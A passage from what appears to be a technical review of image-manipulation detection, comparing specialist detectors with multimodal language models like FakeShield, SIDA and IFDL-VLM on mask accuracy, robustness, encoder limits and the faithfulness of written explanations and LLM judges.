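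TruFor and CoDE are almost equally accurate when averaged over all pictures, but TruFor is clearly ahead when each dataset counts equally. The difference comes mainly from DSO, where TruFor is more than three times as accurate as CoDE. DSO has only 100 manipulated pictures, compared with 920 in CASIA v1, so it hardly affects the average over all pictures.

### The same detector with different training

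TruFor's scores also changed between the two versions of the ForgeryVCR paper. Its mean over these eight sets fell from 0.476 to about 0.36. On DSO it fell from 0.867 to 0.791, which was still the best result, while on Columbia it rose from 0.688 to 0.821, just behind CoDE's 0.853. Retraining is the most likely reason. If so, TruFor may be a worse method than its makers thought, or the new training may have suited it badly.

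Reported scores for the same detector can differ widely between papers. *Propose and Rectify* (2025) gives TruFor an IoU of 0.159 on DSO, which it lists as Carvalho. That is less than a fifth of the 0.867 in the early ForgeryVCR paper, for what should be the same architecture and the same 100 forgeries. *Propose and Rectify* used CASIA v2 as the main training set but allowed official weights for some detectors. Different weights or resized pictures might explain the gap, which needs an explanation before it can be treated as evidence about TruFor itself.

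TruFor still beat SIDA in that comparison. Over ten sets of photographs, the mean IoU was 0.276 for TruFor, 0.284 for PIM (another specialist), and 0.189 for SIDA. On NIST16, however, SIDA scored higher than TruFor, at 0.304 to 0.212.

The ForensicsTok team found a larger gap. They trained or fine-tuned the systems on shared data that included CASIA v2 and the tampered part of SID-Set, then tested them on six other datasets. The specialist SparseViT averaged an IoU of 0.64, compared with 0.44 for SIDA and 0.35 for FakeShield. ForensicsTok averaged 0.68, but it uses features from SparseViT, so its language model did not achieve that score alone.

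Each of these comparisons comes from a team presenting its own system, and that system had the best average score every time. The results for the older systems are more useful, because the teams had less reason to favour one over another. In all three comparisons by teams other than SIDA's, the best specialist matched or beat SIDA, and the only tie was on SID-Set. The best specialist also beat FakeShield in the two comparisons that included it. *Propose and Rectify* did not include FakeShield.

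### When one pixel decides the verdict

The detection results in the same comparisons need to be read as carefully as the masks. Many specialist models output only a probability for each pixel, so researchers have to turn those probabilities into a verdict on the whole picture. Wang and colleagues called a picture manipulated if any pixel had a probability above 0.5.

This rule makes false alarms likely on authentic pictures. A network that wrongly marks one pixel in 100,000 will mark ten in a million-pixel image. Those ten would hardly show in a mask, but one is enough for a false alarm. In the early version, CoDE's overall detection accuracy was 0.51, and two other specialists, HDF-Net and SAFIRE, scored 0.50. On DSO, CoDE had an accuracy of 0.5000 and an F1 of 0.6667, exactly what a system gets by flagging every picture in a balanced set.

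Wang and colleagues interpret such scores as a severe bias towards false positives. That may be part of the explanation, but the rule would give the same scores to a network that makes only tiny errors. Requiring a minimum marked area, chosen on separate pictures, would have been fairer. The rule did not apply to FakeShield and SIDA, because they give a verdict directly.

TruFor has a separate integrity score for the whole picture, and the team seems to have used it, judging by the results. TruFor's overall accuracy was 0.735, higher than FakeShield's 0.689 and SIDA's 0.641. It missed over a third of the pictures in In-the-wild, while CoDE and SAFIRE flagged all of them. The other specialists' poor detection scores are therefore weak evidence that language models detect manipulation better.

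### Compression and noise

Images that circulate have usually lost some detail. Xu and colleagues tested FakeShield on CASIA1+ images with JPEG compression or added random noise, neither of which they had deliberately included in training.

| Condition | CSS | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.876 | 0.543 |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 0.851 | 0.503 |
| JPEG, quality 70 | 0.836 | 0.502 |
| Noise, level 5 | 0.828 | 0.486 |
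| Noise, level 10 | 0.829 | 0.469 |

Compression lowered the IoU by about 8% and the stronger noise by 14%. Xu and colleagues describe the effect as minimal and attribute the stability to the model relying on scene content. That explanation is plausible and fits the AEGIS results, where MLLMs were also more robust than specialist models.

The test was mild, though. JPEG quality 70 leaves a picture looking almost unchanged, and the test did not include resizing, which considerably weakened TruFor's noise fingerprint in Guillaro and colleagues' experiment. The strength of the noise is also uncertain. Xu and colleagues give 5 and 10 as variances, while Wang and colleagues repeat the same results with 5 and 10 as standard deviations. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 has a variance of 100, so it would be much more visible than noise with a variance of 10.

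The FakeShield figures in Wang and colleagues' robustness table are identical to the published ones, so they do not independently confirm FakeShield's results. SIDA's IoU on CASIA v1 was already low for the original pictures, at 0.251 in the early version, and it fell only slightly, to 0.233 at both JPEG settings and 0.220 with the stronger noise.

ForgeryVCR's pixel F1 stayed between 0.68 and 0.71 under the same conditions. Its IoU is harder to interpret because it rose from 0.677 to 0.687 when JPEG quality dropped from 80 to 70, while F1 fell slightly. Wang and colleagues also tested ForgeryVCR and the specialists with blurring, resizing and much stronger noise. At a noise level of 14, ForgeryVCR's detection accuracy was still above 0.70, while TruFor's had fallen sharply. The researchers left FakeShield and SIDA out of these tests because of computing time. FakeShield needed 6.8 seconds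 per image, about 22 times as long as ForgeryVCR.

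## Why can a model describe a scene well and still miss the forgery?

Researchers usually blame the vision encoder for the gap between good descriptions and poor masks. Most MLLMs use an encoder trained to match pictures with captions. It keeps what a caption would mention, such as a boat and a lake, but may lose much of the evidence that someone added the boat. The language model can then describe the scene accurately without information about which object was added. Experiments support part of this explanation, but the encoder keeps some evidence of the edit, so part of the problem must lie in how the rest of the system uses it.

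### What caption training rewards

FakeShield and SIDA both use CLIP as their encoder. CLIP learned from about 400 million captioned pictures. At each training step it receives N pictures with their captions, and the loss for the pictures is

L = −(1/N) × Σᵢ log [ exp(s(vᵢ, tᵢ) / τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(vᵢ, tⱼ) / τ) ]

Here vᵢ is the vector for picture i, tᵢ is the vector for its caption, s is their cosine similarity, and τ is a scaling factor. A corresponding term compares each caption with all the pictures. The loss falls as each picture's vector gets closer to its own caption's vector than to those of the other captions. "A boat on a lake" describes a genuine photograph of a boat and one with a pasted boat equally well, so the loss does not train CLIP to represent them differently.

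Input size matters too. A common version of CLIP takes images only 224 pixels across. Shrinking a 1,000 by 1,000 pixel photograph to that size removes 95% of its pixels before the encoder starts. In Guillaro and colleagues' tests, similar processing badly weakened a noise fingerprint.

Guo and colleagues describe the result as a bias towards semantic plausibility rather than authenticity. If an edited scene still makes sense, its vectors are similar to those of an authentic scene. In one of their two examples, an editor replaced a cat with a different cat, and in the other, an editor added a person to a parade. The captions still fit after the edits, and CLIP's features for the original and edited versions had cosine similarities of 96.3% and 98.5%.

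Two pairs can illustrate how CLIP treats edits, but they are too few to measure it in general. The vectors in each pair also differ more than their cosine similarity suggests. If two vectors have the same length and a cosine similarity of c, the distance between them is √(2 − 2c) times that length, which is 27% for the cats and 17% for the parade. A classifier could use a difference of that size if edits consistently moved the vectors in the same direction. A detector also has to separate edited pictures from authentic ones in general, without seeing the originals, and the similarity between an edit and its original doesn't measure how well it could do that.

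Other teams give the same diagnosis. Wang and colleagues describe current MLLMs as insensitive to low-level forensic information, and also report that reasoning in words can lower accuracy. *FOCA* (2026), which adds frequency information to an MLLM, attributes the problem to methods that use only the picture's colour values. Both papers use the diagnosis to motivate a new system, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a direct test.

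### Do the traces survive in the encoder?

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *Align, Don't Blend* by separating the two kinds of evidence. For one training set, they passed photographs through an image generator's autoencoder, which compresses a picture and rebuilds it. The rebuilt picture shows the same scene but carries traces of the generator. For a second set, they used generated pictures with implausible content and degraded them heavily to suppress those traces. A third set mixed the two.

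Two models were trained on each set: Qwen-VL, an open MLLM, and DINOv2, a vision encoder pretrained on images without captions. Qwen-VL became good at recognising implausible content, even from unseen generators, but stayed largely insensitive to traces when trained only on them. DINOv2 learned the traces but did badly on implausible content. Training on a mixture of the two sets made each model worse at what it had been good at.

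This is better evidence for the main explanation than the cats and the parade, but it doesn't isolate the effect of captions. Unlike DINOv2, Qwen-VL has a large language model between its encoder and its answer, so the traces could disappear in either the encoder or the language model. In addition, the task was to recognise pictures that a generator had produced or rebuilt as a whole, not to locate an edit.

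In *DeCLIP*, Smeu, Oneata and Oneata (2024) tested the encoder without a language model. They froze CLIP and trained a decoder to draw masks from its features. The images were faces in which one of four generative methods had inpainted a part such as the mouth, eyes or hair. They trained a separate decoder for each method and tested it on all four. The table gives the IoU for DeCLIP and two specialist detectors, both when the test method matched the training method and when it did not.

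| System | Same inpainting method | Unseen inpainting method |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen CLIP, last layer, linear decoder | 0.362 | 0.185 |
| Frozen CLIP, layer 21, 20-block convolutional decoder | 0.679 | 0.326 |
| Patch Forensics | 0.693 | 0.204 |
| PSCC-Net | 0.810 | 0.216 |

A linear decoder only takes a weighted sum of each patch's features, and its masks seemed to follow the general layout of a face instead of the inpainted part. The convolutional decoder, which also compares neighbouring patches, nearly doubled the IoU. The second row changes both the layer and the decoder, but separate tests confirmed that larger convolutional decoders did better. CLIP's weights were frozen throughout, so its features must have contained information about the edit.

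CLIP also did better than the specialists on unseen methods. Its larger decoder does not fully explain this, since giving Patch Forensics a similar one lowered its IoU on unseen methods from 0.204 to 0.126. Caption training may therefore help a detector generalise, even though it was not meant to preserve traces. CLIP's IoU of 0.326 is still low, and all the pictures were of faces.

Even if the evidence survives, an MLLM may use it poorly. Smeu and colleagues found that a decoder based on self-attention, the mechanism that language models use, did worse than the convolutional one. Their attention decoder had only two blocks, so this is only weak evidence about what a full language model can do. Features from around layer 7 worked best for inpainting methods in the training data, while those from layer 21 worked best for unseen methods. An MLLM that receives the output of only one late layer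 would miss some of this information.

Small edits are also harder to detect from a summary of the whole picture. A linear classifier on CLIP's single whole-image vector had an average precision (precision summarised over all possible cut-offs) of 93.4% for fully generated faces but 72.8% for inpainted ones. Training the classifier on inpainted faces did not help; it then scored 71.4%. Patch Forensics, which judges small patches separately, reached 95.3%. An MLLM also receives patch vectors, so it doesn't have exactly this limitation, but a score on generated pictures is weak evidence of how well the same features expose a local edit.

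Encoders that learned without captions have similar problems. *GIFTBench* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents ForenScope, a localiser built on DINOv2 with no language model. Dou and colleagues adapted the encoder to classify pictures as real or manipulated, then froze it and trained a mask decoder on features from four of its layers. Average pixel F1 on nine outside collections was 0.671. Using only one layer lowered it to 0.619, and skipping the adaptation lowered it to 0.632. They suggest that features designed to stay stable when the meaning stays the same can suppress weak signs of editing. That would apply to many encoders, whether or not they learned from captions.

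*DINO-FIL* (2026), which uses the newer DINOv3 to locate inpainting, reports that retraining the encoder's later layers improved the masks, but retraining the whole encoder added little. Processing images at high resolution helped substantially, as expected if shrinking them removes traces of manipulation.

### Finding the edit before describing it

To address the bias, Guo and colleagues keep the language model out of localisation. For their system, IFDL-VLM, they train a vision network to produce the verdict and mask, then give the mask to a language model that writes the explanation.

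The vision network starts from CLIP's weights, but training can change them. It classifies the picture as real, fully synthetic or tampered. An attention step uses the three class scores as a query over the patch vectors, and the network averages the result into one vector of 256 numbers. SAM's mask decoder takes this vector as its prompt, as it takes the segmentation token in LISA. Training updates the mask decoder but leaves SAM's image encoder frozen. The losses are the three from SIDA's first phase, with equal weights, but here they train an encoder directly, without a language model in between.

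In the second stage, the language model receives a blend of two sets of image tokens:

T = α × CLIP(x) + (1 − α) × CLIP(x ⊙ M)

ŷ = LLM(T, question)

L = CE(ŷ, y)

Here x is the picture, M is the mask, and x ⊙ M is the picture with everything outside the mask blacked out. The reference explanation is y, and α is 0.5. For the lake photograph, the tokens would be an average of the full scene and the boat alone on a black background. The system uses the true mask during training and the predicted mask afterwards.

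Guo and colleagues say the second term adds low-level cues from the altered region. That seems doubtful, because CLIP also processes the blacked-out picture and the system adds no measurement of noise or compression. The term mainly gives the language model the location of the altered region. As in ForgeryGPT, the explanation depends on the mask, so it can't have caused the mask.

### How much did IFDL-VLM improve the masks?

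On SID-Set, IFDL-VLM classified 99.7% of the pictures correctly, compared with 94% for SIDA. Its masks had an IoU of 0.65, which the paper presents as a gain of 21 points over the best earlier system, SIDA-7B, at 0.44. However, a table in the appendix lists SIDA-13B at 0.54, which reduces the gain to 11 points. The paper also reports a pixel F1 of 0.87, which is too high for a mean IoU of 0.65 under the usual definition.

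The next table gives the IoU on the eight collections used to test FakeShield. The FakeShield figures are for the released version.

| Test set | IFDL-VLM | SIDA-13B | FakeShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA1+ | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| IMD2020 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Columbia | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| NIST16 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| DSO | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Korus | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Faces | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
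| AI edits | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| Mean | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.34 |

IFDL-VLM's headline gain is 13 points over FakeShield, but its lead over SIDA-13B, the stronger competitor, is 9 points. Guo and colleagues count IFDL-VLM as best on seven of the eight datasets, but by IoU it is best on six. FakeShield is slightly ahead on IMD2020, and SIDA is ahead on AI edits, possibly because it had more training on them.

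These results show that a system can draw better masks than SIDA and FakeShield without using a language model. IFDL-VLM's vision network starts from CLIP, so the results don't show that CLIP's caption training is useless for the task. Testing this would require the same network with a different starting point, such as DINOv2.

People also preferred IFDL-VLM's output to SIDA-13B's. Fifty raters compared the two on 40 pictures and chose IFDL-VLM in 65.2% of comparisons and SIDA in 11.3%. The raters saw each mask and explanation together, so they could have chosen IFDL-VLM for its masks rather than its explanations. GPT-5 scored the text alone at 2.44 out of 5 for IFDL-VLM and 1.67 for SIDA.

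Giving the language model the mask had surprisingly little effect on its description of where the edit was. When Guo and colleagues varied α, the CSS for that part of the explanation was 0.65 with the full picture alone and 0.67 with the usual blend. The CSS for the part that names the altered object rose from 0.50 to 0.60, but the main results list it as 0.49 with the same blend, which would mean no improvement. Slightly enlarging or shrinking the mask left the overall CSS unchanged.

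### What happened when SIDA's encoder could change

Guo and colleagues trained SIDA's CLIP encoder, which is normally frozen, on forgeries. This should improve the masks if the frozen encoder is the whole problem.

| Model | Encoder | AUC | IoU | CSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIDA-7B | Frozen | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| SIDA-7B | Trained | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| SIDA-13B | Frozen | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
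| SIDA-13B | Trained | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.73 |

The IoU fell by four points in both models. Guo and colleagues explain that training on a fairly small forgery dataset disrupts the match between image features and language that CLIP learned from its captions, so the language model uses the image tokens less well. The larger model's CSS fell from 0.80 to 0.73, which fits this explanation, but the smaller model's hardly changed.

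The AUC went up, however. The paper lists it with the mask scores, so it probably measures how well the model ranks altered pixels above unaltered ones. If so, the retrained encoder improved the ranking but made the final mask worse, possibly because the fixed cut-off of 0.5 suited the new scores badly. A different cut-off might have recovered some of the lost IoU, so without testing one, it's hard to say that the retrained encoder held less evidence.

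IFDL-VLM also trains a CLIP encoder and reached 0.65, so training the encoder is not harmful in itself. It may be harmful when a language model has to keep using the same features, because the mask loss shifts them towards forensic evidence while the language model still relies on features that match words. IFDL-VLM avoids this conflict by using separate features for the mask and the explanation.

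### Traces inside the language model

*Deep Residual Injection for Full-Spectrum Forensic Signal Perception* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) looked for the conflict layer by layer, using two datasets. The first contained ordinary real and generated pictures, which differ in visible content. The second paired 35,000 photographs with copies rebuilt by Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, so the images in each pair showed the same scene and differed only in the traces the autoencoder left.

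They then trained a linear probe at each layer of Qwen-2.5-VL-7B. A probe is a small classifier that leaves the model unchanged and tests what its internal vectors contain:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the vector at the chosen layer, training adjusts only w and b, and σ turns the result into a probability. Accuracy on the ordinary pictures rose quickly through the early and middle layers and peaked at layers 16 to 20, but on the rebuilt pictures it stayed at about 81% at every layer.

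Lin and colleagues interpret the flat line as a failure to perceive traces, but a simple classifier reaches 81% on that dataset, where guessing would give about 50% because half of the pictures are rebuilt. The classifier has therefore found a good deal of information about the traces, even though the later layers don't make it any clearer. The more serious problem is generalisation. After ordinary LoRA training on the rebuilt pictures, the model scored only 52% on GenImage, a collection of pictures from eight generators.

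Training all the language model's weights let it learn the traces but damaged its other abilities. Its score fell from 0.548 to 0.037 on BLINK, a test of visual perception, and from 0.676 to 0.114 on RealWorldVQA, which asks questions about everyday scenes. Lin and colleagues conclude that learning artefacts directly disrupts the model's semantic representations. However, the BLINK questions are multiple choice, and guessing would score far above 0.037, so the model had probably stopped answering in the required form, perhaps because its training had consisted of questions about real and fake pictures. These scores alone can't show how much knowledge of scenes the model had lost.

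Their remedy, Deep-VRM, sends traces around the early layers. It keeps the original vision encoder frozen and adds a copy with LoRA adapters. The original encoder's tokens pass through the first 15 layers of the language model as usual. Just before layer 16, the system adds the copy's output to the visual tokens:

h̃ = α × h + β × V_a(I)

Here h contains the visual tokens after layer 15, V_a(I) is the adapted encoder's output for picture I, and α and β are both 0.5. In the first training stage, the language model learns from the ordinary pictures. In the second, the first 15 layers stay frozen while the adapted encoder and the later layers learn from both datasets.

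Trained only on the rebuilt pictures, this design scored 96% on GenImage, compared with 52% for ordinary LoRA. Its general abilities barely changed, and its BLINK score matched the original model's 0.548. When both systems were trained on both datasets, Deep-VRM averaged 93.0% over four collections, compared with 72.0% for ordinary LoRA.

The adapted copy starts from the MLLM's original encoder. That encoder seemed unable to detect traces of manipulation, but it became useful after light training, once its output could reach the later layers directly. The original training is therefore unlikely to have irreversibly removed the ability to detect them.

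Accuracy also depended on the layer where the features were added. Adding them at layer 4 instead of layer 16 lowered accuracy on WildRF, a collection of pictures from social media, from 89.5% to 74.8%, but raised it on SynthBuster, a collection of generated pictures, from 94.5% to 96.7%. Moving the entry point also changed how many layers were trained, because the system freezes only the layers before it. Lin and colleagues tested freezing separately and found that training every layer lowered accuracy on WildRF to 83.5%. Freezing therefore seems to account for part of the difference and the entry point for the rest.

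The results support protecting the early layers, particularly for pictures that have circulated online. They agree with the test by Chen, Zhang and colleagues but don't independently confirm it, because the two papers share several authors and use similar rebuilt pictures. Deep-VRM produces no mask to mark the altered area. An autoencoder leaves traces across the whole picture, while a pasted boat may leave them in only a few patches. Deep-VRM's design might help locate the boat, but these experiments didn't test that.

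### What FakeShield lost without its first language model

An experiment by Xu and colleagues seems to contradict the case for keeping language out of localisation. They removed the language model from FakeShield's detection module and sent the question, domain tag and image tokens straight to the localisation module, which then had to write the description as well as guide the mask. The researchers trained this version and the full system for 25 epochs (passes through the training data) and compared the masks on CASIA1+. The reduced version was worse throughout and stopped improving earlier. The paper shows the results only as curves on one test set, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

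The reduced version still had a language model, because FakeShield's localisation module contains one. The experiment therefore compares a system with one language model to a system with two, and neither version works without language. It also changes several things at once, since the reduced version has fewer parameters, gives one module two jobs, and produces the mask without the help of a finished description.

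Xu and colleagues interpret the result mainly as evidence against joint training, and Guo and colleagues' findings are compatible with this interpretation. Both teams got better masks by separating explanation from localisation, though FakeShield starts with the description and IFDL-VLM starts with the mask.

Neither team tested the effect of the order alone. IFDL-VLM leaves out the language model, but it also trains the encoder differently from SIDA and FakeShield, so its better masks could come from either change. A fair test would use the same trainable encoder, mask decoder and losses, and only add or remove a language model between the encoder and the decoder. The effect would probably depend on the kind of edit, since replacing the description with a plain question hurt FakeShield's masks much more on AI edits than on CASIA1+.

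## Do the written explanations reflect the evidence in the image?

An explanation can be good in three separate ways. Suppose a model classifies the lake photograph as manipulated and gives the boat's lack of a reflection as the reason. The explanation is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, grounded if the boat really lacks a reflection, and faithful if the missing reflection helped determine the classification. Jacovi and Goldberg formalised the difference between plausibility and faithfulness, according to *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026).

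An explanation that cites a boat's missing reflection is grounded if the reflection is in fact missing, but it isn't faithful if the model reacted only to a broken noise pattern. The reverse happens when the model misreads ripples as a missing reflection and bases its verdict on that error. Either explanation could convince a reader. Most published scores measure plausibility or grounding, and many mix the two.

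### Readable but inaccurate

Zuo and colleagues had GPT-5 grade explanations of 200 pictures from five collections of conventional edits. For each picture, GPT-5 received the image, the ground truth and the explanation, which it scored out of 5 in four categories. A higher hallucination score means fewer unsupported claims.

| Source of the explanation | Accuracy | Detail | Hallucination | Readability |
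|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.26 | 4.10 | 2.22 | 4.94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.89 | 4.25 | 1.40 | 5.00 |
| FakeShield | 2.41 | 4.44 | 3.07 | 4.95 |
| Foresee with GPT-5 | 3.18 | 4.18 | 3.56 | 4.92 |
| Foresee with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.07 | 4.60 | 3.26 | 5.00 |

Readability scores hardly vary, so they don't help in choosing between the systems. Gemini 2.5 Pro got full marks for readability but the lowest score for accuracy. Detail scores aren't much more useful, because an explanation can describe an unaltered object in detail. The paper's overall score is a simple average of the four categories, so GPT-5's explanations get 3.13 out of 5 even though they score 1.26 for accuracy.

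GPT-5 graded its own output in two of the rows. It gave its unaided explanations a low accuracy score, which suggests that it could detect its own errors when it had the ground truth. Its grades in the Foresee row may still be biased towards its own style, and Zuo and colleagues report no human grades for comparison.

### Which parts of an explanation match the reference?

Guo and colleagues scored the explanations from IFDL-VLM and SIDA-13B in five parts. The table shows the CSS with the reference text and a score out of 5 from GPT-5, which was given the true mask and the reference text.

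| Part of the explanation | CSS, SIDA-13B | CSS, IFDL-VLM | GPT-5, SIDA-13B | GPT-5, IFDL-VLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of manipulation | 0.83 | 0.87 | 2.96 | 3.70 |
| Altered area | 0.61 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 2.45 |
| Altered content | 0.44 | 0.49 | 1.14 | 1.98 |
| Visual inconsistencies | 0.67 | 0.70 | 2.40 | 2.91 |
| Summary | 0.80 | 0.84 | 2.48 | 3.31 |

Both measures are highest for the type of manipulation and lowest for the altered content, which is the part that names the object someone changed. There are only a few types to choose from, and the summary follows a standard pattern, so stock phrases can score well in both. Guo and colleagues recognised this problem and gave those two parts little weight:

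weighted CSS = 0.05 × type + 0.35 × area + 0.40 × content + 0.15 × inconsistencies + 0.05 × summary

This score is 0.62 for IFDL-VLM, and the plain average of its parts is 0.71. Elsewhere, the paper lists a CSS of 0.84 for the system, which on its own would give a much better impression of the same explanations.

The CSS scores for the parts are not perfectly comparable, because CSS may behave differently for a short phrase naming an object than for a whole sentence. GPT-5's scores do not have that problem, but GPT-5 scored the flaws higher (2.91) than the object (1.98), which is odd because an explanation that names the wrong object also lists flaws in the wrong object. Many of the flaws were probably general enough to resemble the reference whatever the object was, even though GPT-5 was instructed to penalise generic phrases.

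Word-matching scores also suggest this. IFDL-VLM scored 0.58 on BLEU-1, which measures overlap in single words, but only 0.03 on CIDEr, which gives more weight to distinctive phrases. Long texts tend to score low on CIDEr, so the 0.03 overstates the problem, but most of the matching words seem to be ones that many explanations use.

### Does the text depend on the mask?

IFDL-VLM's language model receives the mask before it writes, so a wrong mask could lead it to describe faults in an unaltered object. To test this, Guo and colleagues slightly enlarged or shrank the predicted masks and generated the explanations again. CSS stayed at 0.842. With the true masks, it was 0.853.

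They interpret the result as robustness. In their view, the language model relies on the obvious flaws inside the region, so an inexact border matters little. That may be right, but the result would fit equally well if the text depended little on the region. The comparison with the true masks makes this second reading more likely. The predicted masks had an average IoU of only 0.65 on SID-Set, so replacing them with the true ones must have corrected some serious errors, yet CSS rose by only 0.011. CSS may also be too coarse to detect a change, because swapping "boat" for "pier" leaves most of an explanation unchanged.

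Guo and colleagues also describe the language model as a second check on the mask. They argue that if the mask covers a genuine region, the model can still report natural lighting and smooth boundaries, because its training included authentic pictures. They do not measure how often this happens. Training used the true masks, so it included no examples of a mask over an unaltered object in a tampered picture.

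A more informative test would move the mask from the altered boat to the genuine pier. If the model then listed faults in the pier, its explanation would be based on the mask. If it still described the boat, its explanation would be based on the image. If it described the pier as genuine, it would be checking the mask, as Guo and colleagues suggest. Enlarging or shrinking a mask around the boat cannot distinguish these cases, because the boat stays inside the mask.

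### What readers prefer

In Guo and colleagues' user study with 50 raters, IFDL-VLM won 65.2% of the votes and SIDA-13B won 11.3%. The rest were for a tie (10.9%) or neither system (12.6%).

Raters had to choose the output that was closer to the ground truth *and* more convincing overall, so a single vote combined the accuracy of the mask, the accuracy of the text and its plausibility. Guo and colleagues conclude that IFDL-VLM's explanations are "significantly more faithful", but the raters could not judge faithfulness because they had no information about what had determined either system's verdict.

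In *EviStress*, Jing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had people rank anonymous written answers about 100 faces. Their fine-tuned system, also called EviStress, had an average rank of 1.74 out of 4, and the next best, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, had 2.53. This method avoids the problem of masks, but the verdict can still influence the ranking. An explanation of a wrong verdict is unlikely to rank well, and on the larger pool from which the 100 faces came, EviStress was right 71% of the time and Qwen2.5-VL-7B 31%.

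The paper's sample answer about a fake picture of a woman shows how an explanation can seem thorough without being specific. It mentions unnatural eyes, misaligned features and smooth skin, then adds "overly bright highlights or missing or inconsistent shadows". A reader can't check that last claim because it lists three alternatives without saying which one applies.

### How reliable are LLM judges?

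Jing and colleagues also had three open models score the explanations out of 5. The table gives each system's average score for the faces it classified correctly.

| Source of the explanation | LLaVA-1.5-7B as judge | Qwen2.5-VL-7B as judge | InternVL2.5-8B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1.68 | 3.70 | 4.03 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3.00 | 4.00 | 4.66 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 2.23 | 2.92 | 3.36 |
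| EviStress | 3.51 | 3.94 | 4.57 |

The judges apply the scoring scale quite differently. LLaVA's explanations got 1.68 from one judge and 4.03 from another. EviStress has the highest average score, but LLaVA was the only judge that ranked it first. The other two judges scored Qwen's explanations slightly higher.

Plausible writing can also bias a judge. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept each image, question and answer the same and changed only the explanation. None of the tasks was forensic. The main set had 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that often cause models to report things that aren't there. GPT-5.4 mini wrote the explanations and the answers, of which 96 were wrong and 84 correct. Fourteen MLLMs, including versions of Gemini 3, GPT-5.4, Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3, judged the answers from the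 image without a reference answer.

| Explanation given to the judge | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Ordinary justifications misled the judges as much as arguments that used 41 persuasion techniques. When a judge had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect" after seeing it without an explanation, it found the answer acceptable in 36 to 39% of cases after a plausible explanation was added, but in only 10% after the addition of generic text that didn't support the answer.

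The judges did not become clearly worse at telling right from wrong. They became more willing to accept any answer. Cai and colleagues separated the two effects with signal detection theory. If W is the share of wrong answers rejected and C the share of correct answers rejected, then

d′ = z(W) − z(C)

c = ½ × [z(W) + z(C)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, d′ measures how well the judge discriminates, and a lower c means the judge accepts answers more readily. At the average rates in the table, a plain justification lowers c from −0.46 to −0.84 but raises d′ only from 0.54 to 0.61. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points because the judges also accepted more of the correct answers, so reporting accuracy alone would not reveal most of the problem.

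Another experiment resembles a forensic report more closely. On a separate set of questions about objects in photographs, 12 judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers when they saw no explanation and 57.5% when they saw one. When Cai and colleagues also drew a red box around the object named in the answer, the rate fell to 50.3%. The box seems to have made wrong answers more believable, even though it showed only where the object was. A mask might have the same effect, but nobody measured that here.

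The effect averaged about 20 points for the open models, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when they had an explanation. Telling judges to be conservative, or to answer the question themselves first, helped on average but not always. The conservative instruction raised Gemma 3-12B's rejection of wrong answers by 22.7 points but lowered InternVL3.5-8B's by one point.

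Zuo and colleagues and Guo and colleagues used judges that had the ground truth, which should make them harder to mislead than judges that have to check claims against the image alone.

### ExplainFake-Bench

Lin, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Before Reasoning*, introduced ExplainFake-Bench, on which GPT-4o scores explanations of AI-generated images. It uses five criteria:

- correctness: whether the final verdict is right
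- specificity: whether the text gives concrete, identifiable details
- logical consistency: whether the reasoning is coherent
- factual accuracy: whether the text agrees with what the picture shows
- instruction following: whether the answer has the required format

A wrong verdict brings a large penalty. Factual accuracy measures grounding, and specificity makes grounding easier to check, but none of the criteria measures faithfulness. The table includes Forensic-Chat, which Lin and colleagues developed, and FakeVLM, an earlier fine-tuned detector.

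| Model | Correctness | Specificity | Logical consistency | Factual accuracy | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.13 | 2.94 | 3.24 | 3.20 | 3.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.87 | 4.03 | 4.15 | 4.03 | 4.16 |
| FakeVLM | 4.09 | 1.69 | 2.65 | 2.34 | 2.50 |
| Forensic-Chat | 4.54 | 3.95 | 4.40 | 3.82 | 4.42 |

FakeVLM was right more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its explanations were much worse. Lin and colleagues also show that it gave nearly identical replies to different questions, including some unrelated to forensics. When they asked it only to describe a picture, it still gave a forensic verdict. Text that doesn't change with the question is probably a memorised template, although a template can happen to fit a picture.

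Forensic-Chat has the highest average score, 4.23 compared with 4.05 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its lead comes from correctness, logical consistency and instruction following, but Gemini scored higher on specificity and factual accuracy, the two criteria that concern the picture.

Gemini's score of 4.03 for factual accuracy is also far above the 0.89 for accuracy that GPT-5 gave it in Zuo and colleagues' test. The two tests used different pictures, judges and scoring rules, and describing a generated picture correctly is easier than finding a local edit. An explanation can agree with what is visible and miss the alteration completely, so a high score for factual accuracy doesn't show that the explanation has found the forgery.

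### Comparing claims with labelled flaws

A stricter way to measure grounding is to have people label the visible flaws, then count how many of a model's claims match those labels. *EviDet* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this with the deepfake benchmark TriDF, without training any of the systems on it.

| Model | Detection accuracy | Labelled flaws mentioned | Claimed flaws without a matching label |
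|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, untuned | 0.621 | 0.256 | 0.807 |
| FakeShield | 0.405 | 0.025 | 0.975 |
| FakeVLM | 0.474 | 0.006 | 0.995 |
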